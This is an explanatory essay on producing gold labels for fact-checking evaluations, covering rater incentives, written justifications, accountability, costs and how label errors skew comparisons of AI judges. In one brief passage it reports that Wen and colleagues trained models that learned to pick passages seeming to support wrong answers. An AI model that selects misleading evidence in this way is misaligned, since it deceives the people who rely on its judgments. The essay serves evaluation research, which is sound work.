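Known-answer items are expensive to make, so some projects reward raters for giving the same verdict as others who saw the same item. If most people report what they find, matching them usually means finding the truth. There is some evidence that this can improve work. Of the four performance-based schemes that Shaw, Horton and Chen tested, only the one that penalized workers for disagreeing with others made a statistically significant difference.

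In its simplest form, however, the scheme can pay raters more for not checking. If 85% of the statements are true, two raters who each catch 70% of errors and wrongly flag 5% of true statements agree 86% of the time. Two raters who mark everything true agree every time and earn more.

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013) proposed a remedy in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*. Payment depends on how often two raters agree on the same item, minus how often their verdicts match on different items, where any match is a coincidence. Raters who mark everything true match 100% of the time in both cases, so they earn nothing. The two careful raters match on 86% of shared items and 75% of different ones, so they earn pay for the 11-point difference.

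Paying raters for matching a randomly chosen colleague works as long as they make their mistakes independently. But raters who use the same search engine often make the same mistakes. Suppose the top search results repeat a false claim, and 70% of raters accept it. A rater who searches further and finds the error has a 30% chance of matching a colleague by marking the claim false, and a 70% chance by marking it true. The scheme then rewards the rater for not reporting an error that careful checking should uncover. A rater who expects this also has less reason to look past the first page of results.

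An accuracy bonus can have the same flaw if its "known answers" are really majority labels. The Google DeepMind study used such labels, so a participant who found an error that the trained raters had missed was less likely to earn the bonus. Planted errors avoid this problem. A project that can plant only a few errors should base the bonus on those and use disagreement between raters to choose which items to recheck.

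## Requiring written justifications

A project can require a written justification for any verdict, and a reviewer can check whether it is sound without knowing the answer in advance. An accuracy bonus can only reward verdicts on items whose answers the project already knows. Requiring a justification may also help raters find errors, since looking for a source may show them that a claim is wrong. But raters who have already decided may simply defend a guess.

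### Four kinds of justification

Project managers can ask raters for a quotation, a reason in their own words, a separate reason for each claim, or a reason that another rater will read. Each of these requirements could help raters detect errors, but raters can meet any of them without checking properly.

| Justification | How it could help | How a rater could get around it |
|---|---|---|
| A quoted passage with its link | The rater has to open a page and find the relevant sentence | Quote the first page that repeats the claim |
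| A reason in the rater's own words | Writing the reason down may expose a gap in it | Restate the claim, or write "several sources confirm this" |
| A reason for each claim | The rater can't skip part of a sentence | Use the same page for every claim |
| A reason that another rater will read | The rater expects a challenge, and the reader may know something the writer missed | Write whatever the reader is likely to accept |

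A rater checking the claim that the Lawson chain of shops "was first established in 1975" could quote a page that gives this year for the Japanese company and never learn that the brand began as an American dairy store in 1939. Explaining the verdict might help more than quoting a source in this case, because a rater who writes "1975 is when the Japanese company began" may notice that the claim is about the brand.

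When a sentence contains several claims, it matters that raters give a separate reason for each. In the sentence about algae, a page on phosphorus would seem to justify the verdict on the whole sentence even if the rater had never looked up nitrogen.

### Quoting from web pages

McDonnell, Lease and colleagues, in *Why Is That Relevant?* (2016), asked workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to judge whether web pages were relevant to a search and to support each judgment with an excerpt from the page. Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues described the method more fully in *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing* (2020). Across 10,000 judgments, the excerpts made the results more reliable, and workers who were used to the task needed almost no extra time to supply them.

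The time saving may not carry over to fact-checking. A worker judging relevance already has the page open and has probably seen the passage that decided the judgment. A factuality rater who would otherwise rely on memory or search previews has to find and read a page first. For raters who already do this, copying out a sentence should add little time. The finding also applies only to experienced workers.

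The gain in reliability could have come partly from discouraging careless people. Someone who clicks at random can judge a page in two seconds but can't supply a sensible excerpt that fast. Trained fact-checkers are probably less likely to be careless, so a project that employs them may gain less.

Some verdicts are also harder to support with a quotation. A page about gardening contains no sentence proving that it is irrelevant to a search for car insurance, so the worker can only copy a typical sentence from it. Fact-checkers have the same problem with a made-up claim that no page contradicts.

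Excerpts are also useful after the rating. In *Crowd vs. Expert*, Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2018) collected about 25,000 judgments on 5,000 document-topic pairs and used the excerpts to study why crowd workers and experts disagreed. When a rater's verdict differs from a gold label, the quoted passage likewise helps a reviewer see whether the rater misread the source or the label is wrong.

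### Showing the reasons to someone who disagrees

In 2016, Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues introduced MicroTalk, a system that uses written reasons to make people reconsider their answers. A worker answers a question and may have to justify the answer. The worker then sees someone else's written argument for the opposite answer and can change their own.

*Cicero* (Chen, Bragg and colleagues, 2018) compared this method with live discussion. Workers read a sentence and decided whether it showed that a person had lived in a certain place. The official rules for this are not obvious. For example, a national official counts as living in her country, but a city official does not count as living in her city. The researchers chose 23 difficult questions and accepted only workers who had passed a quiz and answered three easy questions correctly.

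In the discussion group, workers who disagreed argued in a chat window until they agreed or gave up. The other group used the researchers' own version of MicroTalk.

| | Reading one counter-argument | Live discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 12 | 38, in three batches |
| Gain in average accuracy | 6.8 points | 16.7 points |
| Average number per worker | 16.8 | 7.7 |
| Average time for each | 14 seconds | 225 seconds |

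Discussion raised accuracy significantly more, but each discussion took nearly 17 times as long as reading a counter-argument, partly because people had to wait for each other's replies. Chen and colleagues recommend keeping such slow methods for the hardest tasks, such as building difficult test sets. A set of gold labels for testing automatic judges is much like a difficult test set.

The experiment also offers a hint about whether writing a reason improves accuracy when nobody reads it. Workers in the discussion group had to justify every first answer before any discussion, while workers in the other group had to justify an answer only if nobody before them had given it. If writing a reason helped much, the discussion group's first answers should have been more accurate, but the researchers found no significant difference in any of the three batches. The groups were too small to rule out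 a modest benefit. Workers may also have chosen an answer before writing the reason, so the writing would have had little chance to change it.

Nangia and colleagues (2021) reached a similar result in *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol for Difficult NLU Data Collection Tasks?* They randomly assigned workers to one of four ways of writing multiple-choice reading questions that would be hard for language models. Asking workers to explain their questions did not make the questions harder, but training workers, sending them feedback from experts and keeping only those whose work the experts approved did. This result may not apply to fact-checkers, because writing a hard question is very different from spotting a wrong date, but it suggests that a project should have somebody read the explanations and respond to them.

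A second experiment in *Cicero* tested discussion on a word puzzle with seven to ten possible answers. The accuracy of twelve workers rose from 66.7% to 98.8%. However, they could talk to several partners in turn and reuse good arguments from earlier discussions, and they earned more for ending with the correct answer.

The discussions seem to have worked mainly through argument. Chen and colleagues read the transcripts and attributed 79% of the changes of mind on the question about where people lived to a convincing argument, and 18% to learning the rules. The benefit may not have lasted. On four new questions that workers answered alone, those who had taken part in discussions got 73.9% right, compared with 69.3% for those who had read counter-arguments and 66.7% for those who had done neither, but these differences could be due to chance.

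For fact-checking, argument has a more basic limit, which is that two raters who both miss an error have nothing to argue about. Suppose two raters each catch 70% of errors and wrongly flag 5% of true statements, and that they make their mistakes independently. In a set of 1,000 statements, 200 of them false, the results would be as follows:

| | False statements (200) | True statements (800) |
|---|---|---|
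| Both say "false" | 98 | 2 |
| They disagree | 84 | 76 |
| Both say "true" | 18 | 722 |

The raters would have to discuss 160 statements. If they settled every disagreement correctly, they would catch 182 of the 200 errors, or 91%. Real raters would make the same mistakes more often, so they would gain less.

Chen and colleagues' workers also had the sentence and the rules in front of them, so they could resolve a dispute by reasoning from them, whereas fact-checkers often disagree because one found a page that the other didn't. In that case, a link may settle the matter in seconds, and reading one another's evidence could achieve most of what a live discussion would at far lower cost.

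### Answering for the method or for the result

Raters may also work differently just because they expect someone to read their reasons. Psychologists call this accountability. Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed the research in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* and found that it improves judgment only under certain conditions. People were most likely to think hard and question their own reasoning when they learned, before forming an opinion, that they would have to explain themselves to an audience that

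- was well informed and had a good reason to ask
- cared about accuracy
- had not revealed its own views
- was more interested in how they reached the judgment than in the outcome.

Without these conditions, accountability could do harm. People who knew the audience's opinion tended to move toward it. Those who found out only after they had committed themselves tended to defend what they had already said.

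One reason to ask for the evidence before the verdict is that a rater who has already clicked "true" will look for pages that support that answer. If the form asks for the most relevant passage first, the rater can still be surprised by it. The project should also hide the current label and any automatic judge's verdict from the rater.

The last condition distinguishes accountability for process from accountability for outcomes. Raters accountable for outcomes have to be right, while those accountable for process have to show a sound method, such as checking the date on a primary source and searching for evidence against the claim. An accuracy bonus already makes raters accountable for outcomes, so a reviewer who reads the justifications can add accountability for process by scoring the search. The reviewer might give full marks for a thorough search that ended in the wrong verdict, and few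 for a lucky guess.

Accountability cannot supply knowledge that a rater lacks. It can also make people give weight to irrelevant details, which in fact-checking might mean flagging harmless imprecision. Most of the studies Lerner and Tetlock reviewed were about judging people or making decisions from information the researchers provided, so they do not show how much longer an accountable rater would search the web.

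### When only "false" needs a reason

Requiring a reason only when the rater finds a fault makes "true" the quicker verdict, even for a rater who suspects an error. Projects may choose this rule because they often want to know what is wrong with an answer.

In *Assessing Large Language Models on Climate Information*, Bulian, Schäfer and colleagues (2024) required raters to explain low ratings. They hired 32 people with a degree in a climate-related field to rate answers about climate change that language models had given in 2023. Raters said on a five-point scale how far they agreed with statements such as "The answer is accurate." A box opened only if they chose one of the two lowest points, and they then had to say what was wrong by ticking items on a list or by choosing "other" and writing their own.

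Low ratings took longer than high ones, and the researchers note that having to give a reason for low ratings may have added to the time. That can't fully explain the difference, because top ratings were also quicker than middling ones, and neither required a reason. Raters probably need more time when they have doubts. Since every rater worked under the same rule, the study can't show whether anyone gave a higher rating to avoid writing a justification.

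Bulian and colleagues also wrote 30 test answers, each with one known fault. Without AI help, at least one of three raters identified the fault in 83% of the answers, at least two did in 60%, and all three did in 33%. These shares imply that a single rater identified the fault about 59% of the time on average. The average rose to 71% when raters saw GPT-4's critique of the answer. Because every test answer had a fault, the test gives no false alarm rate, and the gain may partly reflect raters becoming more willing to criticize.

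The critiques also gave raters a ready-made reason for a low rating. Raters who had never seen critiques gave GPT-4's ordinary answers an average of 4.49 out of 5 for accuracy, while raters who saw critiques gave them 3.67. The critiques may have revealed real problems or led raters to see problems that didn't exist, but some of the difference could have arisen because a low rating had become easier to justify.

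Ticking a fault on a list is also weak evidence that a rater has understood it. The fault in one test answer was its reliance on anecdotal evidence. All the raters scored the answer low for accuracy, but they ticked "incorrect" instead of that fault. Among low accuracy ratings in the main study, raters did not agree well on whether "incorrect" was the right description. Their agreement ranged from 0.01 to 0.45 depending on the model, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

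Requiring written justifications only for "false" verdicts could make raters miss more errors without anyone noticing. Suppose, as an invented example, that raters would normally catch 70% of errors. When they have to document each "false" verdict, they let a quarter of the errors they would have caught pass because finding the proof takes too long. They also raise fewer false alarms, since they can't find proof against most true statements.

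| | No reason needed | Only "false" needs a source |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 70% | 52.5% |
| False alarm rate | 5% | 2% |
| *d′* | 2.17 | 2.12 |
| Accuracy, if 20% of statements are false | 90% | 88.9% |
| Errors missed per 1,000 statements | 60 | 95 |

Accuracy falls by only about a point and *d′* hardly changes, but the raters miss over 50% more errors. The remaining flags would also look better because each one would come with a source.

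### Asking for evidence either way

If only one verdict requires evidence, raters can avoid work by choosing the other. The remedy is to require evidence for both. A "true" verdict would need a passage that states the claim, and a "false" verdict one that contradicts it. Raters would then have to open a page even for statements that merely sound right, which is where they miss errors.

Most of the added work comes from true statements. In the example without a rule, raters flag 180 of 1,000 statements. Requiring justifications only for "false" verdicts adds three hours of work if each one takes a minute, and requiring them for both verdicts adds nearly 17.

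A strict rule for marking statements "true" could also create false alarms. Bulian and colleagues asked raters whether three passages from a Wikipedia article supported each key point in GPT-4's answers. Of 1,033 key points, 12% had full support, 55% had partial support and 33% had none. The passages contradicted only four points. Whether an answer had support was almost unrelated to its accuracy in other ratings, and one answer without support scored 4.7 out of 5. A rater who has to find a perfect quotation in a few minutes will often fail even when the statement is true.

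Raters therefore need a third option, "no evidence found", with a list of the searches they tried and the pages they opened. The list should take about as much effort as a quotation, or raters will use the third option to save work. The project also has to keep these verdicts separate from "false" until someone has reviewed them, because some of the claims will be invented and others will be true but hard to document.

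The project could reduce the work by asking raters for evidence on only a random fifth of the items, whatever the verdict. Raters would know this rule from the start but learn which items it applied to only after giving each verdict, so they would have a reason to find a source every time. Raters who gave a verdict without a source would be tempted to look for one that fits their answer, so the project would have to record which pages they opened before the verdict.

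It is uncertain how much any of these rules would improve factuality ratings. None of the experiments by McDonnell, Kutlu, Chen or Nangia and their colleagues involved checking model answers. Niwa and colleagues had professional annotators record a link and a passage for claims made by models, but they had no comparison group that skipped this step. A project can run the comparison itself by randomly assigning raters to give no justification, to justify only "false" verdicts, or to justify both "true" and "false" verdicts, and counting how many planted errors each group catches. It should keep the time cap generous, since otherwise the groups that write justifications will have less time to search.

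### Justifications written by AI

Raters can now ask a chatbot to write their justifications. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), a September 2026 article on the news site 404 Media, draws on internal documents and interviews with three contractors on OpenAI projects. Two said that people had lost their jobs for using AI, and one said this happens "all the time". Another contractor admitted to using AI and shared what appeared to be a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of the work.

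Mercor, a company that hires contractors for this work, told 404 Media that its contracts prohibit the use of language models and that it removes anyone it catches using them. OpenAI gave no detailed public reply in the report, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*. These accounts do not show how commonly contractors use language models. The jobs Cox describes also involved rating and criticizing ChatGPT's responses, which is broader than checking facts.

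Contractors who review other people's work check for AI use by looking for repeated words, punctuation typical of AI, such as frequent em dashes, and work that arrives very quickly. One document tells them to judge the overall pattern rather than rely on a single clue. It forbids AI-detection software, which it calls unreliable, and warns them not to tell raters what made them suspicious.

Each of these signs also occurs in honest work. Some people often use dashes, and an expert may finish an easy item in a minute. Reviewers rarely find out whether a suspicion was right, so they can't learn how often they accuse honest raters. Keeping the signs secret makes them harder to evade but also makes it harder for an honest rater to answer an accusation.

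Older safeguards do little to stop raters from submitting justifications written by a chatbot. Chen and colleagues set a minimum word count and blocked pasting into the form, but a chatbot can meet any word count, and a determined rater can retype its answer. Blocking paste would also make exact quotations tedious to supply. Polished writing doesn't show that a rater is good at the job, either. Drapeau and colleagues suggested selecting workers whose justifications were more complex than average, but in *Cicero*, once workers had proper training, this measure had no significant correlation with the accuracy of their first answers.

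The greater danger for gold labels is that a rater who gets a reason from a chatbot may also take its verdict. If a related model then serves as the automatic judge, the project is partly testing a model against itself, and answers with errors that both models miss will be marked correct.

An exact quotation is harder to fake than a paragraph of prose because software can check it against the source. The check has four steps:

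1. Save a copy of the linked page when the rater submits the verdict.
2. Remove differences in spacing, line breaks and quotation marks from both texts.
3. Search the page for the quoted words.
4. Send any quotation that doesn't appear to a person, who checks whether the page has changed, sits behind a paywall or never contained the words.

This catches invented quotations but not every use of AI, because a chatbot with web access can supply a real passage and a working link. A real passage is useful even if a chatbot found it, since a reviewer can read it and decide whether it settles the claim. In the Google DeepMind study, raters who saw quotations selected by an AI were more accurate than those who worked alone.

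Software can check whether a quotation appears in the source more easily than whether it supports the verdict. Wen and colleagues trained models that learned to pick passages that seemed to support a wrong answer, and a hurried rater can do the same by leaving out a qualification in the next sentence. A reviewer should therefore read a random sample of the quotations in context, including some for undisputed "true" verdicts.

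## What slower checking costs a gold-label set and what it buys

Longer time limits, extra raters and written justifications all make gold labels more expensive. The cost of the rating work is

cost = items × raters per item × (minutes + overhead) × wage per minute.

The minutes are the average time a rater spends checking one item. The overhead is paid time spent on anything else, such as loading the page or copying out a quotation.

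Suppose a project needs labels for 1,000 statements, 200 of them false. Raters earn $20 an hour, use all the time allowed, and need one minute of overhead per item. The detection rates in the table come from the invented error-time curve used earlier.

| | 4-minute cap | 10-minute cap |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of work, one rater per item | 83 | 183 |
| Cost, one rater per item | $1,667 | $3,667 |
| Cost, three raters per item | $5,000 | $11,000 |
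| Errors that one rater per item catches | 101 | 152 |
| Errors that one rater per item misses | 99 | 48 |

With one rater per item, the longer cap costs $2,000 more and lets raters catch 51 more errors, at about $39 per additional error. Raising the cap again to 13 minutes would cost another $1,000 and let them catch only five more, at about $200 each.

A longer time limit may cost less than this, because raters often finish early, as Zhu and colleagues' students did. A project should therefore base its budget on the average time from its pilot.

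The formula leaves out work that a project does once per item, however many people rate it, such as choosing the statement and removing personal information. These fixed costs affect whether it is better to check each item more carefully or to check more items.

### When label errors only blur a comparison

Many projects use gold labels to find out which of two automatic judges is better. Suppose that every verdict is either "true" or "false", that a share *e* of the gold labels is wrong, and that these errors have nothing to do with which items the judges get wrong. A judge agrees with the label when both are right or both are wrong. If its true accuracy is *a*, its measured accuracy is

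*a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e* = *e* + *a*(1 − 2*e*).

When we subtract one judge's score from the other's, the first *e* cancels out, and the measured gap is (1 − 2*e*) times the true gap. If 10% of the labels are wrong, a true gap of five points is measured as four. *Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) derives the same result for any two programs that sort items into two classes.

A smaller gap takes more items to detect. For an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, a project needs roughly

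*n* = 7.85 × *d* / *g*²

items, where *d* is the share of items on which the judges disagree and *g* is the measured gap. Label errors don't affect how often the judges disagree with each other, but they shrink *g*, so the number of items grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2*e*)². The table shows this for two judges that disagree on 10% of items and have a true gap of three points.

| Labels that are wrong | Measured gap | Items needed |
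|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 points | 870 |
| 5% | 2.7 points | 1,080 |
| 10% | 2.4 points | 1,360 |
| 20% | 1.8 points | 2,420 |
| 25% | 1.5 points | 3,490 |

As long as the errors are unrelated to the judges' mistakes, a project can make up for hurried labels by collecting more of them. Whether this saves money depends on how much accuracy the raters lose by working faster. The first and third rounds of the Google DeepMind study can serve as an illustration:

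| | First round | Third round |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes per rating | 2.4 | 4.6 |
| Individual ratings that were wrong | 24.9% | 17.3% |
| Items needed for each one that perfect labels would need | 3.97 | 2.34 |
| Minutes of rating for those items | 9.4 | 10.8 |

Rating at the faster pace takes about 70% more items but 12% less rating time in total. The two paces break even when each item has a fixed cost of about 27 cents, the price of 50 seconds of rating at $20 an hour. Preparing a statement from a real conversation could easily cost more than that, which would make the slower pace cheaper overall.

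These figures don't isolate the effect of time, since practice also differed, and the unaided raters' pace in the third round is unknown. If those raters took less than about four minutes per sentence, the slower round was more efficient even without fixed costs.

Label errors also distort the score of a single judge. A project that knows its error rate can correct for this with

*a* = (*m* − *e*) / (1 − 2*e*),

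where *m* is the measured accuracy. A judge that agrees with 84% of the labels when 10% of them are wrong has a true accuracy of 92.5%. But this correction, like the rest of the calculation, works only if the judge and the raters make unrelated mistakes.

### When label errors favor the worse judge

Hurried raters and a weak judge may well miss the same errors. Suppose 200 of 1,000 answers contain an error, and hurried raters flag 120 of these and no correct ones. Judge B flags exactly the same 120. Judge A flags those and 60 more that contain errors.

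| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors flagged, of 200 | 180 | 120 |
| True accuracy | 98% | 92% |
| Agreement with the gold labels | 94% | 100% |

The worse judge gets a perfect score, and the better one, A, loses six points for catching errors that the raters missed, even though only 8% of the gold labels are wrong. If those wrong labels had been unrelated to the judges' mistakes, A would have led by about five points. Having raters check 10,000 answers at the same pace would only increase confidence in the wrong result.

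Less extreme cases can also reverse the order. The comparison depends entirely on the items where the judges disagree. If A alone is right on *N*<sub>A</sub> items and B alone on *N*<sub>B</sub>, and the labels are correct for shares *q*<sub>A</sub> and *q*<sub>B</sub> of these, A's measured lead, in items, is

(2*q*<sub>A</sub> − 1) × *N*<sub>A</sub> − (2*q*<sub>B</sub> − 1) × *N*<sub>B</sub>.

This is Dorner and Hardt's formula in simpler notation. Suppose the judges disagree on 100 items, and A is right on 60 of them and B on 40, so A's true lead is 20 items. Suppose also that the raters label 95% of B's 40 items correctly but only 60% of A's 60, because the errors in those 60 are harder to find. The labels then favor A by 12 on its 60 items (36 to 24) and B by 36 on its 40 (38 to 2). B appears to lead by 24 items, even though A really leads by 20 and 74 of the 100 labels are correct.

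This could easily happen in fact-checking. A hurried rater may catch a wrong date but overlook a missing qualification, and so may a judge that looks only at the top search results. The risk is greater if developers trained the judge on labels from hurried raters, since it may have learned to accept the same errors.

Slower checking can correct this kind of error because it raises *q*<sub>A</sub>. In the first example, A moves ahead once raters find more than half of the 60 errors that only A catches. Until they do, buying more items doesn't help.

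### More raters or longer checks

A project can also pay for more raters per item and use the majority label. If five raters were each right 75.1% of the time and made their mistakes independently, the majority label would be right about 90% of the time. With three independent raters at the third round's accuracy of 82.7%, it would be right 92% of the time. The majority labels in the Google DeepMind study fell well short of both figures, so the raters must often have made the same mistakes.

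Multiplying the pace by the number of ratings gives a rough cost for each kind of label:

| Label | Rater minutes per sentence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One rating, first round | 2.4 | 75.1% |
| Majority of about 5.5, first round | 13.1 | 80.6% or 84.7% |
| One rating, third round | 4.6 | 82.7% |
| Majority of about 3.6, third round | 16.7 | 85.8% |

A single rating from a slower, practised rater took about a third as much time as a majority vote of quick ratings and was roughly as accurate. Practice explains some of this, but a project can also build practice by keeping the same raters.

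Voting raised accuracy more in an extra round of Jain and colleagues' study, where raters saw search results and quotations that the AI had selected. On the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, individual ratings were 75.1% accurate and majority labels 84.5%. Perhaps raters misinterpreted the same evidence in different ways, and voting can cancel out such mistakes. It can't help when nobody finds the page that contradicts a claim. A project can learn which problem is more common among its own raters by giving each known-answer item to several of them and comparing individual verdicts with majority ones.

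Dorner and Hardt argue that majority labels usually waste ratings if the only aim is to find the better of two judges, even when raters make independent mistakes. Three such raters who are each 75.1% accurate produce a majority label that is 84.5% accurate. For every item that perfect labels would require, a project using these majority labels needs 2.1 items with three ratings each, or 6.3 ratings. With one rating per item, it needs only 3.97 ratings.

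Dorner and Hardt prove that one label per item is best for sufficiently large budgets. They also tested nearly five billion combinations of settings numerically and found the same for smaller ones. Their result has exceptions, two of which matter here:

- Items may be expensive to obtain. With ratings of 2.4 minutes, the majority of three becomes cheaper once each item has about three minutes of fixed cost.
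- The label errors may favor the worse judge. Single labels can then point to the wrong winner, and so can majority labels if the raters share their mistakes.

The best use of the money is different again when a project needs labels to train a judge. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) trained language models on mixes of accurate labels, priced at $1 each, and weaker ones, priced at $0.10. Buying only the cheap labels worked best with $64 or less, mixtures did best from $256 to just under $1,024, and buying only accurate labels was best above $1,024. A large budget therefore favors quality in training, because once the model has enough examples, it gains more from better ones.

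### Spending the long checks on disputed items

When two judges agree on an item, its label doesn't affect the gap between their scores. If the goal is only to compare the judges, slow checks can be limited to the items where they disagree. In the example of judges A and B, that is 60 of the 1,000 answers. At 20 minutes each, one rater could check them in 20 hours, compared with 333 hours for the whole set. If the rater gets all 60 right, A's agreement with the labels rises to 100% and B's falls to 94%.

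The ranking is now correct, but A's score is too high. A misses 20 errors, and the gold labels for those answers are also wrong because only disputed answers got a slow check. A later judge that caught all 20 would score 98% and look worse than A. A gold set that people will reuse for new judges therefore also needs slow checks on some undisputed answers. In this example, both judges marked 820 answers "true", and a random sample of 100 of these would contain two or three of the missed errors, which is enough to show that A's score is inflated but not to estimate by how much.

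Checking only disputed items also fails if the project wants to compare the judges' confidence. Two judges can give the same verdicts while one's confidence is a much better guide to when it might be wrong. This matters to a project that lets a judge decide the cases it is confident about and sends the rest to people. Kuboyama (2026), in *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?*, studied such comparisons by measuring how many errors remain as a program answers a growing share of the items, starting with those it is most confident about. A confident mistake counts for more than a doubtful one, so even an item on which the programs agree needs a label.

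The savings are then much smaller. In ten tests with image classifiers, Kuboyama's method needed 68–91% of 10,000 labels to identify the best confidence score with certainty. Accepting a very slightly worse choice reduced this to 50–67%.

A single AI judge's confidence can also help identify where human work is most useful. Jain and colleagues accepted their AI fact-checker's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and used the majority human verdict for the other 280 sentences. The combined labels were right 89.3% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone and 80.6% for people alone. At the first-round pace, collecting 5.5 ratings per sentence takes about 61 hours for those 280 sentences and about 419 hours for all 1,918.

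This method produces accurate labels efficiently, but it is a poor way to make a gold set for testing judges. The AI supplies the label for 85% of the sentences, so a similar model would get credit for repeating the AI's mistakes. The measured accuracy may also be slightly too high, because Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they measured accuracy.

### What real label sets cost and what audits found

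For *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) had freelancers check biographies written by three language models against Wikipedia. One group split each biography into short facts, starting from a model's draft list, and another group marked each fact as supported, not supported or irrelevant. The freelancers earned $15–25 an hour, and labels for one biography cost $4.

At those wages, $4 pays for 10 to 16 minutes of work. The average biography had 26 to 41 facts, depending on the model, so a rater had about 14 to 37 seconds per fact, or less if the $4 also covered splitting the text. Raters in the Google DeepMind study worked far more slowly, but the freelancers could usually check a whole biography against one Wikipedia page.

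Min and colleagues estimated that paying people to check 6,500 biographies would have cost $26,000, so they used an automatic checker instead. If raters worked more slowly, spending two minutes on each fact at $20 an hour, a biography with 34 facts would cost about $23 to check, and all 6,500 would cost about $147,000.

The quick labels were fairly consistent, but some were wrong. For a tenth of the data, two freelancers labelled the same facts and agreed on 88–96% of them, depending on the model. When the researchers examined 30 of the "not supported" labels, they found three mistakes. One was the rejection of the fact that Zamfir Arbore had worked for the newspaper *Românul*. Wikipedia's page on Arbore doesn't mention this, but its page on the newspaper does, so a rater who opened only the first page would wrongly reject the fact. With a sample of 30, the true share of mistakes among rejected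 facts could be anywhere from about 2% to 27%. The researchers didn't check accepted facts, so they couldn't tell how often raters had accepted false ones.

A later audit suggests that many more of the labels were wrong. *Long-Form Factuality in Large Language Models* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2024) introduced SAFE, an automatic checker that looks up each fact with Google Search and costs about $0.19 per response. SAFE agreed with the *FActScore* raters on 72% of roughly 16,000 facts. The researchers examined 100 of the disagreements and judged SAFE right in 76 and the human label right in 19.

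If those 100 cases are typical, and the labels are correct wherever SAFE and the raters agree, SAFE was right on about 93% of the facts and the human labels were right on about 77%. Treating the human labels as gold would have put SAFE's accuracy at 72%.

The audit probably exaggerates the raters' mistakes. They had to decide whether Wikipedia supported a fact, while SAFE could use the whole web, so some labels counted as wrong were correct answers to a narrower question. The estimate also favors SAFE, because it counts any error that both SAFE and the raters missed as a correct verdict. Still, the original agreement rates of 88–96% did not reveal the problem, because two people who consult the same page can agree even if a better source would prove them both wrong.

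Checking long AI research logs takes many hours, even at 10–20 seconds per piece. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) audited 20 complete logs of AI agents researching questions on the web. They split the logs into about 8,800 pieces, mostly claims and actions, and two annotators with master's degrees in computer science checked all of them. One pass took 25–50 hours. The paper doesn't specify whether that is for each annotator, but one person working at that speed would need 24–49 hours to check 8,800 pieces. If so, three rounds with two annotators took about 150–300 hours.

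The annotators' agreement was high, at 0.83 out of 1 after allowing for chance. They then discussed every difference until they agreed. This took little work compared with rechecking everything, but it couldn't correct mistakes they had both made. At two minutes per piece, a single pass by one person would have taken 293 hours. Zhan and colleagues used the labels to improve an automatic evaluator, where a few remaining errors do less harm than in a published gold set.

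The *DeepFact* specialists spent 25 minutes per claim, which cost nearly $13 at their average pay, compared with 10–15 cents per fact in *FActScore*. Few projects could pay that much for thousands of labels, but many could for a few hundred disputed ones.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan and colleagues, 2025) shows how much work it can take to correct a set after its release. It contains 2,500 very difficult questions for testing language models, each with a reference answer. Expert reviewers didn't have to verify the full solution to a question if that would take more than five minutes. FutureHouse, a research organization that builds AI systems for science, later estimated that published research contradicted about 29% of the answers to text-only questions in chemistry and biology. The exam's organizers did their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions and found that experts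 disagreed with about 18% of the answers.

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, then went through the whole exam. Outside experts judged each question and answer, several language models attempted each question eight times, and a further group of experts made the decision. For questions that needed repair, two teams independently proposed corrections and the researchers' own experts chose or combined them. The outcome was as follows:

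| Result | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted unchanged | 668 | 27% |
| Corrected | 1,143 | 46% |
| Still uncertain | 689 | 28% |

Many of the corrections affected only the worked solution, which doesn't count toward a model's score, but others changed the correct answer. One question was about speculative decoding, in which one language model drafts text and another accepts or rejects it. The question was how often the second model would accept the draft if both were the same model. In theory the answer is always, but the reference answer was less than always because of small rounding differences between computer operations, so a model that gave the theoretically correct answer lost the point.

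On text-only questions where Zhai and colleagues had corrected the question or the answer, the accuracy of seven models rose by 30 to 40 points, and GPT-5.2 moved from third place to first. The order stayed the same over all the text-only questions, but Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5.2 narrowed from 7.1 points to 4.9. Label errors that favored no model would have made the original lead too small, so correcting them should have widened it. The errors therefore seem to have favored some models over others. However, the corrections could have been biased too, because the reviewers used models' answers as part of their evidence.

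The five-minute rule doesn't explain all of these errors. The questions are much harder than ordinary fact-checking, and a reviewer could not have checked some of them even in an hour. The organizers also kept only questions that leading models had failed, which removes a larger share of the sound questions than of the faulty ones. Suppose that 5% of submitted questions have a wrong reference answer, and that models fail all of these but correctly answer 80% of the sound questions. Out of every 100 submissions, 5 faulty and 19 sound questions remain, so about 21% of the final set is faulty.

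When a project fills its gold set with statements on which automatic judges disagreed with quick human labels, many of those statements will be there only because the human label is wrong, so they need the longest checks.
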